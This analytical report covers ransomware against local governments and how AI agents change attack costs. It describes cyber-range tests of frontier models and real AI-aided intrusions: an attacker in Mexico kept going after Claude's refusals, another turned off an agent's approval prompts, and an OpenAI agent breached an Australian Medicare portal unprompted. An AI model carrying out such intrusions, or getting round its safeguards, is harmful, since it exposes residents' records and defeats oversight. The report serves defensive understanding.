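Many ransomware trackers get their data from leak sites, where criminals name victims and publish stolen files to pressure them. A victim that pays quickly may never appear there. Suppose criminals attack 100 towns a year, and 70 pay and stay off the sites. A tracker that relies on leak sites finds 30 victims. If only 50 towns pay the next year, the tracker finds 50, an increase of two-thirds with no increase in attacks. Totals also differ between trackers. For the first quarter of 2026, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 victims on leak sites across all sectors, while Compare the Cloud's *Ransomware attacks up 20% year-on-year* (2026) reports a total of 2,676 from the security company NordStellar.

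Victims are also more willing to say that they refused to pay than that they paid. Comparitech knows of 36 US government bodies that paid a ransom and 222 that did not, which would mean that only 14% paid. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 72% of state and local government organisations paid, the highest rate of any sector. The survey covers many countries, and its figure probably describes only organisations whose data criminals had locked. Even so, the gap is so wide that public records probably miss many payments.

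Disclosure rules affect the counts too. In the first half of 2025, governments confirmed half of the attacks that trackers listed against them, compared with 32% in health care, 31% in education and 8% in business, according to Information Security Buzz (2025). Counting only confirmed attacks therefore overstates governments' share of victims. It also overstates the American share, because reporting rules in the United States make attacks easier to confirm. Comparitech's *On average, government offices suffer a month of downtime after ransomware attacks* lists 1,133 confirmed attacks worldwide from 2018 to 2024, of which 525 (46%) were in the United States. In the first half of 2026, when the count included unconfirmed attacks, the American share was 31%.

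Attacks on suppliers are especially hard to count. UT Austin (2026) reports that no Texas college or university had a confirmed ransomware attack in the first half of 2026. But in May hackers broke into Instructure, which makes the Canvas teaching software, and the breach reached nearly 9,000 institutions. A tracker could record this as one attack on a business. Maley cites research by Black Kite that found a supplier breach harms 5.28 other organisations on average. This suggests that many public bodies are harmed by attacks that are not counted as attacks on them.

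### Do criminals attack small bodies more often?

Two estimates of how often criminals attack public bodies differ by a factor of more than 300. Comparitech recorded 88 American victims in 2024. If all of them were local governments, that would be about one in every 1,000 of the country's 91,438 local governments. *The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2024* (Mahendru, 2024) reports a Sophos survey in which 34% of state and local bodies had experienced a ransomware attack within a year.

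Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. Sophos includes attacks that the victim stopped before any data was locked, and these rarely become public. Its survey covered 270 IT and security leaders worldwide, so it leaves out the many tiny bodies that have no such person. The Census Bureau's total includes some special districts that have hardly any computers to attack. Sophos and Comparitech also show opposite trends. Sophos found that the attack rate had halved since its previous survey, while Comparitech's American count doubled between 2022 and 2023, roughly the same period.

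Neither source shows whether small bodies are attacked more often than large ones. Comparing their rates requires the number of victims and the total number of bodies in each size group. Suppose small towns make up 90% of all municipalities and 60% of municipal victims. Most victims would then be small towns, but a small town's risk would be one-sixth of a larger municipality's. Frequent local news reports of attacks on small towns are therefore compatible with small towns being at lower risk than larger ones.

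There is weak evidence that larger public bodies are attacked more often. American City & County's *Cities and counties can take key steps to avoid costly ransomware attacks* reports a count for part of 2024 from Motorola Solutions' threat-sharing alliance for public safety agencies. Municipalities made up 51% of the attacks on local government entities in that count, with 108 victims, although they are only 21% of American local governments. Townships and special districts, which are often smaller and run fewer services, must therefore make up a smaller share of the attacks than of local governments. The comparison is rough, because the alliance may have included victims in other countries, but it fits the University of Maryland finding that more populous counties expose more services to the internet.

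Small organisations fare worse once an attack begins. In the 2026 Sophos survey, organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before criminals locked data or began extortion, while those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46%. These figures cover all sectors. Many towns have fewer than 100 employees, so the gap could be wider for the smallest public bodies. Small towns also have less money for recovery. The mean recovery cost for state and local bodies in the 2024 Sophos survey was $2.83 million, more than double the previous year's figure, according to American City & County.

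### Staff, money and old systems

The largest regular survey of local capacity is the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, in which organisations score their own security from 1 to 7 against a federal framework for managing cyber risk. The recommended level is 5. The 2024 edition, which ran from October 2024 to February 2025, had 4,151 participants, 3,538 of them local, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025). Even if each local participant were a separate government, they would make up less than 4% of the country's local governments.

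The review is also a poor guide to change over time because its mix of participants has shifted. The 2018 edition had only 669 participants, 277 of them local governments, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2018 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)*. Local bodies have since risen from 41% of participants to 85%. When thousands of small towns join a survey once dominated by states and larger governments, the average score can fall even if every participant has improved.

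Small local governments may have only one or two IT employees. Nick Sellers, of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, told TechNewsWorld that the average municipal IT department in Alabama has 2.2 people, who also fix printers and update the website. Maley, once Pennsylvania's security chief, says a town or county usually has one IT employee, and companies keep trying to hire that person at twice the salary. He thinks town councils do care about security but choose pothole repairs when the two compete for money, because residents photograph potholes and complain. Nathan Wenzler, of the security company Optiv, says some water districts and other small agencies may have no IT staff at all.

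Data on state governments are fuller, because the security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands answered the NASCIO and Deloitte survey launched in October 2025. Only 22% reported a budget increase of 6% or more, down from 40% in 2024, and 16% reported a cut, compared with none two years earlier. The share who thought their staff had the necessary skills fell from 47% to 22%. The share who named a lack of available professionals as a top-five barrier also fell, from half in 2022 to 22% in 2026. The survey report suggests that states can now find candidates but lack the budgets and posts to hire enough of them. Small colleges face similar limits. In polling cited by UT Austin, they expected to cut IT budgets by a median of 8% to 10% in 2025–26, and about half were under hiring freezes.

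The share of chiefs with low confidence in local security depends partly on the question. The 63% reported earlier were judging public universities as well as local governments, while coverage of the same survey in Smart Cities Dive (2026) gives 43% for local governments.

The state chiefs named old equipment among their three main barriers, along with more sophisticated threats and too little money. Many old systems also lack multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, according to ITIF. Sellers notes that when Alabama's free assessments find an unsupported firewall or an outdated server, the town has to pay part of the replacement cost. Frequent backups seem to shorten outages, as in Fort Scott. Comparitech credits them for the shortest in its database, while the longest, in the city of Newport, lasted 343 days.

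### Do higher scores mean fewer attacks?

The Nationwide Cybersecurity Review's summary doesn't show whether raising a town's score from 3 to 5 would make an attack less likely, because it doesn't include participants' later attacks. Researchers could match participants' scores to the attacks in Comparitech's database, which doesn't list victims' scores, but known attacks are rare. At Comparitech's 2024 rate of one in 1,000, about four of the review's 4,151 participants would have a known attack in a year. Even if participants were ten times as likely as other bodies to be attacked, there would be about 40, so a reliable comparison might need several years of data.

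The results would also be hard to interpret. Larger governments probably have higher scores and more internet-facing systems, so higher scores could go with more attacks even if good security helps prevent attacks. A town may also buy better protection after an attack, which would raise its score. Researchers would need to compare bodies of similar size, using scores from before the attack.

Simple checklists of protections have similar weaknesses. Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026) found that in 97% of the attacks that began with stolen login details, the victim had some form of multi-factor authentication. This shows that having the protection somewhere is not enough. An organisation can require a second proof of identity for email but not for an old remote-access account, or for staff but not for suppliers. The survey does not show that the protection is useless, because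 it gives no comparable figure for organisations that were not attacked.

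## How do AI agents change the cost and speed of an attack?

Known ransomware attacks hit only about one in 1,000 American local governments a year, although far more are badly protected. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an explanation for gaps of this kind in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed, which is hard to explain if attackers go for whatever is weakest. Florêncio and Herley argued that a criminal who attacks many people needs a method that is profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

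The cost of an attack may explain why a town with one IT employee and untested backups can go years without one. If so, cheaper attacks would remove some of the town's protection, as in Varian's model of attacker and defender.

### The attacker's profit rule

An attack is profitable on average when *q·p·R* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the chance of breaking in, *p* is the chance that the victim then pays, *R* is the ransom, and *C* is the cost of each attempt, successful or not.

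Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 25% chance of breaking into a town's computer systems, that one victim in five pays, and that the ransom is $100,000. The average return is 0.25 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $5,000 per attempt. A human crew that spends $8,000 on each attempt would lose money and stay away. An attacker using an AI agent that costs $500 per attempt would make an average profit of $4,500.

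| Chance of breaking in | Average return | Crew costing $8,000 | Agent costing $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | Attacks | Attacks |
| 25% | $5,000 | Stays away | Attacks |
| 12.5% | $2,500 | Stays away | Attacks |
| 2% | $400 | Stays away | Stays away |

A town could have deterred the crew by cutting its risk of a break-in from 50% to 25%. Halving the risk again would not deter an attacker using the agent, who would still profit until the risk fell to 2.5%.

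Because the two chances are multiplied, a town can also lower the attacker's return by reducing *p*. Backups that an intruder cannot reach make it easier to refuse payment. Cutting both *q* and *p* to slightly less than a third of their starting values would bring the return below $500, and that may be more realistic for a small town than cutting *q* alone to a tenth.

If 1,000 towns resemble this one, the crew makes nothing from any of them. Someone with the agent could spend $500,000 attacking them all, break into about 250 and collect a total of $5 million from about 50. Lower costs also make small ransoms worthwhile. This may help explain why the median demand on government bodies fell to $100,000 in the first half of 2026, although criminals may have had other reasons for asking for less.

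### What the rule leaves out

After a break-in, somebody usually has to negotiate with the victim and launder the money. If this work costs *h* per break-in, the attack is profitable only when *q*(*pR* − *h*) is greater than *C*. In the invented example, using the agent still yields an average profit of $4,000 per attempt when *h* is $2,000. Since *h* would have to reach $18,000 to eliminate the profit, wages alone are unlikely to protect the town.

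Attackers' limited time might still protect a small town. A crew that can handle only 50 negotiations a year will choose the victims likely to pay the most, and most small towns would not be among them. Cheap break-ins would then let the crew choose from more potential victims without increasing the number of towns it extorts. This limit would disappear if agents could handle the negotiations too.

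Police attention also grows with the number of victims, especially when an attack stops emergency calls. A criminal who uses the same tool against hundreds of towns gives defenders hundreds of chances to recognise it, and one team's warning can protect the rest. Both effects give criminals a reason to choose fewer, larger targets. However, the rule covers only ransom, and criminals can also sell stolen records or use them for fraud. It also does not apply to attackers working for a hostile state, who may not need to make a profit.

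### Wide and targeted attacks at once

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, applies a similar calculation to language models. It defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to use it. To cover that cost, criminals have had to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich victim and using one crude method on many.

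The cost of developing an attack has protected people who use unpopular software. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so attackers get a better return from the popular program. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to change this by finding simple flaws in little-used software cheaply. Small governments are likely to be affected, since programs for court records, permits or utility billing often have few customers.

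Language models could also tailor the extortion to each victim. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The model also found that an executive was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100.

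A town's files contain police reports, welfare claims and children's records. If an agent can pick out the most damaging of them, the town has a stronger reason to pay even if its backups work. A tailored threat could therefore raise *p* again in a town that had lowered it by improving its backups.

Mistakes by the model do little to discourage this kind of crime. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Their weakest assumption, which they acknowledge is a simplification, is that criminals can freely exchange time for money. It leaves out the shortage of negotiators, which might still protect small towns. In May 2025, they judged models less capable than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and some of their attacks too expensive for wide use. Tests in 2026 show that both judgments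 are already out of date.

### Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can run attacks without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

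AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, in three of ten. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office IT, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack operational technology. AISI also tracks the length of shorter security tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The next two leading models exceeded both trends.

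AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weaknesses planted for the models to find. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models took control of the target part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

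These figures cover only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to choose targets, set up the agent and pay for servers. Even so, the median cost of breaking into a fairly well-protected network was about a third of the $500 in the invented example. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind AISI's first two ranges, found that performance kept rising with the computing power used, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount, so paying for more makes more sense against a rich target than against a small town.

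Models also do well against real products. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Criminals do not have unrestricted access to the best models, because developers build in safeguards against misuse and can ban users. Developers lose that control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap holds, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, will be available to download between about March and June 2027. AISI is uncertain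 whether the gap will change.

Open models can be very cheap to run. At list prices, AISI put the cost of one long attempt at a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open Chinese models. A low price per attempt helps a criminal only if enough attempts succeed, and the cheapest model got less far. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

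### What the test networks lacked

AISI's early ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models began with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

Zero Energy had much stronger protection, including security software on individual machines, a separate workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. But Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also switched off the models'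 safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

Some of these gaps matter less for a small town than for a large company. An intruder in Henley's city with the one-person IT department would also have met little resistance, and Fort Scott's flat network had fewer internal barriers than Zero Energy's. Real towns have old software, careless users and services hosted by outside companies, which Zero Energy lacked and which could help or hinder an attacker. Old software, for example, is easier to break into but can behave in ways that confuse an agent.

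Other researchers have added some defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of public ranges, includes protective software on individual machines, and the agents tested there sometimes altered their attacks to get past it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on the same networks with and without a defender. The attacking agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals when unopposed, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% when a second AI agent defended. In one simulated business network, the defended attack took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines, but the attacker still got in. The lead researchers work for a security company, Alias Robotics, and tested one of its models as a defender, so they had some interest in showing that AI defence works. Still, the comparison suggests that an attacker's success depends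 heavily on whether anyone is there to respond.

### More flaws and less time to fix them

AI tools also help researchers and software companies find flaws, and each flaw they disclose gives towns another update to consider. In Quinlan (2026), *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*, Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security says the number of disclosed flaws rose from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 in October 2026. Rose attributes the rise to more people searching with better tools, not to software suddenly getting worse.

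About 90% of disclosed flaws are not practically exploitable, according to Rose. That leaves roughly 1,700 exploitable flaws in October 2026, or 55 a day, across all products. If the same share applied a year earlier, there were about 14 a day. A town uses only a small fraction of these products, but somebody has to work out which flaws affect it and which of those are dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that the products a town uses account for 2% of the disclosures. The town would have about 340 flaws to check each month, and about 34 of them would matter. Checking all 340 at five minutes each would take about 28 hours, before anyone installed an update. That is most of a working week for one person, and a town may have only one or two IT employees. A supplier's automatic updates would do much of this work, but not for equipment the supplier no longer supports.

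Attackers are also getting faster. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack has already fallen to days, and AI could cut it to hours. Suppose a town installs updates every 30 days, and a supplier publishes a fix just after the latest round. If attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the town is exposed for ten days. If they need two, it is exposed for 28. Weekly updates would protect the town completely from the slower attackers and leave it exposed to the faster ones for up to five days.

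After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A two-person department cannot reliably install fixes that quickly, since they arrive at night and during holidays, and a bad update can stop a service. Taking an unused system off the internet is more practical because it is a single job and leaves the town with less to update in a hurry.

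The growing number of disclosures could leave governments that update promptly safer than before, because criminals can no longer use a flaw against customers who have installed the supplier's fix. Governments that fall behind face attackers with a longer list of published flaws. The NCSC expects such a "digital divide" by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large proportion that do not.

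### Old flaws and stolen passwords

Much of the evidence from real attacks suggests that AI has not changed how criminals get in. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none that used a new kind of weakness. The tools gave attackers no ability they could not have obtained elsewhere, and were noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC said good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that when AI models accidentally reached real systems during security tests that summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

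In early November, British experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The "marked rise" that the NCSC reported three weeks later does not necessarily contradict this, because it concerned attacks that use AI. Some of those may have replaced attacks that the same criminals would otherwise have carried out by hand.

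The attack on Hackney exploited a dormant account and missing updates, which supports the case for basic controls. Yet the council had far more staff than a small town and still left the account in place, so small bodies may struggle to apply those controls. Such an oversight might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the NCSC now warns that an attacker with AI tools can find a forgotten key in minutes.

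The profit rule also makes partial protection less valuable. A town that uses multi-factor authentication for only some of its accounts might halve an attacker's chance of breaking in. That could have deterred the crew in the invented example, but it would not deter someone with the $500 agent. The basic controls still work, but they now have to cover nearly every account and machine. Current tools are noisy, but that helps only towns where someone is monitoring the alerts, and future tools may be quieter.

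Zero Energy weakens the claim that AI only speeds up old methods. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools to get through services that followed good security practice. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. For now, safeguards restrict what the public can do with those models. The criminals the NCSC described mostly use cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones, so their capabilities will probably improve as open models catch up.

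## What have AI-run attacks on public bodies done so far?

Attackers have used AI agents to break into government bodies in Mexico and to search the network of a Thai ministry. In the best-documented case, a person supervised while the AI wrote and ran most of the commands. The known victims are mostly national agencies, state governments and big-city services. These cases show what such attackers can do to a public body, but provide little evidence of how often they target small ones.

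### Nine public bodies in Mexico

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican federal, state and municipal bodies with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attack while searching online for traces of hackers. The attacker had left records publicly accessible, including long conversations with Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit has not identified the attacker and does not think a foreign government was responsible. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group.

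The attacker typed 1,088 instructions over 34 sessions, and Claude ran 5,317 commands in response, or about five per instruction. These figures come from Gambit's full report, which SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) summarises. Claude generated about three-quarters of the commands the attacker ran remotely. A separate program sent data from 305 tax authority servers to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on them. It would normally take a team of people to work out what hundreds of unfamiliar servers do and which are worth entering.

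The attacker still gave the agent an average of 32 instructions per session. A second company, Trend Micro, found more of the conversations on a server the attacker had used to control hacked machines. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* reports that these logs show break-ins at six government bodies in nine days around New Year. The attacker interrupted and corrected the agent whenever it went off course. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Gambit also found that the attacker had broken into several victims' systems by hand.

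Claude refused or questioned some requests throughout the campaign, but the attacker was running code on a live government server about 40 minutes after the first refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI each banned the attacker's accounts. OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports unless the refusals concerned other requests.

The attacker relied on familiar weaknesses, including 20 catalogued software flaws, reused passwords and systems that their suppliers no longer supported. The table lists what Gambit says the attacker took or reached, and how each body responded. A dash means that these accounts don't include the body's response.

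| Public body | Reported loss | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Dismissed the report |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Found no breach |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | Email server | – |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle and 3.6 million property owner records | No immediate comment |
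| Jalisco | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
| Michoacán | 2.28 million property records | No immediate comment |
| Tamaulipas | System that manages staff accounts | No immediate comment |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement and 5,000 bid records | No immediate comment |

Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of the 195 million taxpayer records must belong to companies or former taxpayers, or be duplicates. The civil registry figure is less certain. SOCRadar gives about 220 million records, but Gambit's report, as quoted by Live Science, gives only 295, perhaps because the word "million" is missing.

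The victims' denials are not conclusive either. The tax authority's dismissal, which SC Media reported, and Jalisco's claim that only federal networks were affected both came before Gambit published its full evidence in April. Gambit says the attacker took over Jalisco's central servers and planted hidden software across 20 state agencies. If so, this is a clear case of one break-in spreading through a connected government, as the weak-link argument predicts.

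Besides stealing records, the attacker put residents at further risk by building a live connection to the tax authority's data and a tool that used it to forge official tax certificates. Gambit's researchers do not know what, if anything, the attacker did with the identities.

### The water utility in Monterrey

Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment, helped Gambit investigate the attack on Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that the AI had written. The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it.

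Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the operational technology. Nobody had asked it to look for industrial systems, and the attacker showed no real knowledge of them, but Claude recognised what the server was and marked it as a valuable target. It researched the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had reached the equipment that runs the water system.

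The login page required only a password, so the utility was protected partly by the strength of that password. SOCRadar also credits up-to-date software and careful handling of passwords with stopping the attacker from spreading further through the office network. The utility serves a metropolitan area of more than five million people, so it can probably afford more of these precautions than a small water district can.

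Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment, but make that equipment easier to notice for someone already inside the office network. It also says it does not currently see attackers using autonomous agents to disrupt industrial systems. These conclusions are more convincing because Dragos sells monitoring for such systems and would profit from alarm. But Dragos is describing what attackers have done rather than what the newest models could do. Claude Mythos Preview has already completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial control equipment.

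Attacks on Latin American utilities continued after February. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked activity from April to June 2026 that affected federal ministries in Mexico and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The evidence that AI played a part is weaker for these attacks. It consists mainly of a chat program for language models on a server the attackers used, and numbered scripts that look like trial and error, though people who write and fix their own scripts often number them as well.

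### Agents left to work alone

An attacker who targeted Thailand's Ministry of Finance gave an AI agent more freedom by turning off the prompts that ask a person to approve risky commands, according to *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). The report comes from the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko, who found three openly accessible folders on a server in Hong Kong between July 9 and 13, 2026. The folders held 585 files, including attack code, stolen passwords and logs from Hermes, a free AI agent that anyone can download.

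The logs show Hermes looking for ways to gain wider access to a Ministry of Finance machine and listing files in a directory the operator had told it to search. The files included personnel records dating back to 2012. Hunt.io found no evidence that the files had left the network and could not tell how the attacker first got in. The ministry has not confirmed a breach, according to PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised*.

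Hunt.io says that Hermes largely drove the attack, but the main folder of agent results held only five logs, and many of the other files were scripts that a person could have run. The logs show that an agent worked inside a government network without step-by-step approval, but not how much of the whole operation it carried out.

In May 2026, an attacker in Zhuhai, China, used the AI agent Hermes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42 recovered one session in which the agent, given a single initial task, chose which software flaws to pursue, downloaded public attack code and searched for exposed systems. It found 25,209 Chinese systems running one product, sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and identified three with vulnerable versions. Every attempt to break in failed, mostly because the targets required a login.

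The same attacker did better by hand than with the agent, taking data from three organisations, running commands on 11 other systems, and spending several days exploiting a flaw at a Malaysian government body. The comparison isn't a fair test because the manual attacks targeted different software. Unit 42 thinks the agent came close to succeeding and that targets with weaker default settings would have been compromised. It also says the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes, which seems high for a search that probed about 40 systems.

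### What Anthropic found among its users

An AI company can see attacks through the accounts of people who misuse its models. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including government bodies. That November, it reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets worldwide and had succeeded in a few cases. Independent researchers disputed the November report because Anthropic published no technical traces that others could check, according to Check Point Research.

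Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail, including technical traces for several cases. It covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

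Anthropic found that the AI's autonomy varied widely between attacks. Some attackers used Claude as a programming assistant, while others let groups of agents work against several victims for hours or days. People generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm.

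An attack's speed may matter more to a small town than its autonomy. One attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A break-in that fast could be over before the town's only IT employee arrived at work in the morning. Even with about three days to respond, St. Paul's staff had to shut down their network.

The report also describes an attack on a software provider in which criminals, using AI agents for nearly all the work, reached data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic does not identify the customers, so it is unclear whether they included public bodies. Still, the attack shows that agents can use a breach of one supplier to reach many of its customers.

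Anthropic expects lower labour costs to make it worthwhile for criminals to attack targets they once ignored, which follows from the attacker's profit rule. The cases do not establish that this has happened to towns, because the named victims are mostly national agencies, companies and political groups. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so attacks on small towns could be too ordinary to make the list.

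### Easy targets first

Amazon's account of one campaign gives the best evidence of how an AI-aided criminal chooses victims. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. The firewalls had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Amazon's finding that the attacker exploited no flaws in the firewalls themselves.

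In some networks, the attacker then stole password databases and tried to get into backup systems, which Amazon thought could be preparation for ransomware. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attacker showed little interest in particular countries or industries. A town with an exposed firewall and a weak password could have been hit as easily as a company.

The attacker Amazon described moved on to easier targets when they met stronger defences. Under the profit rule, cheaper attacks should make criminals more willing to try well-defended places, but this attacker had limited skill and hundreds of easy victims, so persisting would have wasted time. Trend Micro also saw the agent in the Mexican campaign fail where organisations had configured their systems well. Good basic security therefore still protected individual bodies, but it did not reduce the number of attacks if the attacker went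 elsewhere.

### Ransomware with no one at the keyboard

In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. It named the attacker JADEPUFFER. The agent broke into an internet-facing server through a flaw that already had a fix, and collected passwords. It then moved to a company's production database, locked 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

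Sysdig inferred that the agent acted autonomously from how the attack looked, not from a recording of the agent's instructions. Its evidence included the quick corrections and the plain-English explanations of each step in the attack code, which human criminals rarely write. Sysdig's later account still refers to an operator behind the agent, so a person presumably set it up. PCrisk notes that Sysdig could not work out where the agent got the database password. A person may have supplied it, in which case the agent did less on its own than Sysdig's description suggests.

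The extortion failed. The agent never saved the decryption key, so paying would not have recovered the data. According to PCrisk, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note matches an example address that appears throughout public documentation, and the model may have copied it from its training data. If so, the criminal could not have collected a ransom. A town in the same position would have lost its records whether or not it paid, unless it had backups the agent couldn't reach.

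None of the accounts above attributes a ransomware attack on a town, city or county to an AI agent. JADEPUFFER's victim is not known to have been a public body. The attacker Amazon described may have been preparing for ransomware, and the 2025 extortion campaign affected government bodies, but neither account describes an agent locking a town's files.

Some of the attacks that Comparitech and others have counted as ordinary ransomware could have involved AI, or even been carried out by an agent. A town with little monitoring may have no record of the commands an intruder ran. The clearest signs of an agent in the Mexican and Thai cases came from the attackers' own servers, which a town's investigators seldom see.

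### An agent with no criminal behind it

AI agents can also break into public bodies' systems without anyone intending it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

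This case has more in common with the accidental break-ins during security tests that summer than with the criminal cases. Nobody was seeking a ransom or stolen records, so the profit rule does not apply, and banning malicious users would not have prevented it. The same basic protections help against both accidental and criminal intruders. The delay is a greater concern for small bodies, because those that do not monitor their own networks may depend entirely on the AI developer to tell them about a breach.

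### Who did the investigating

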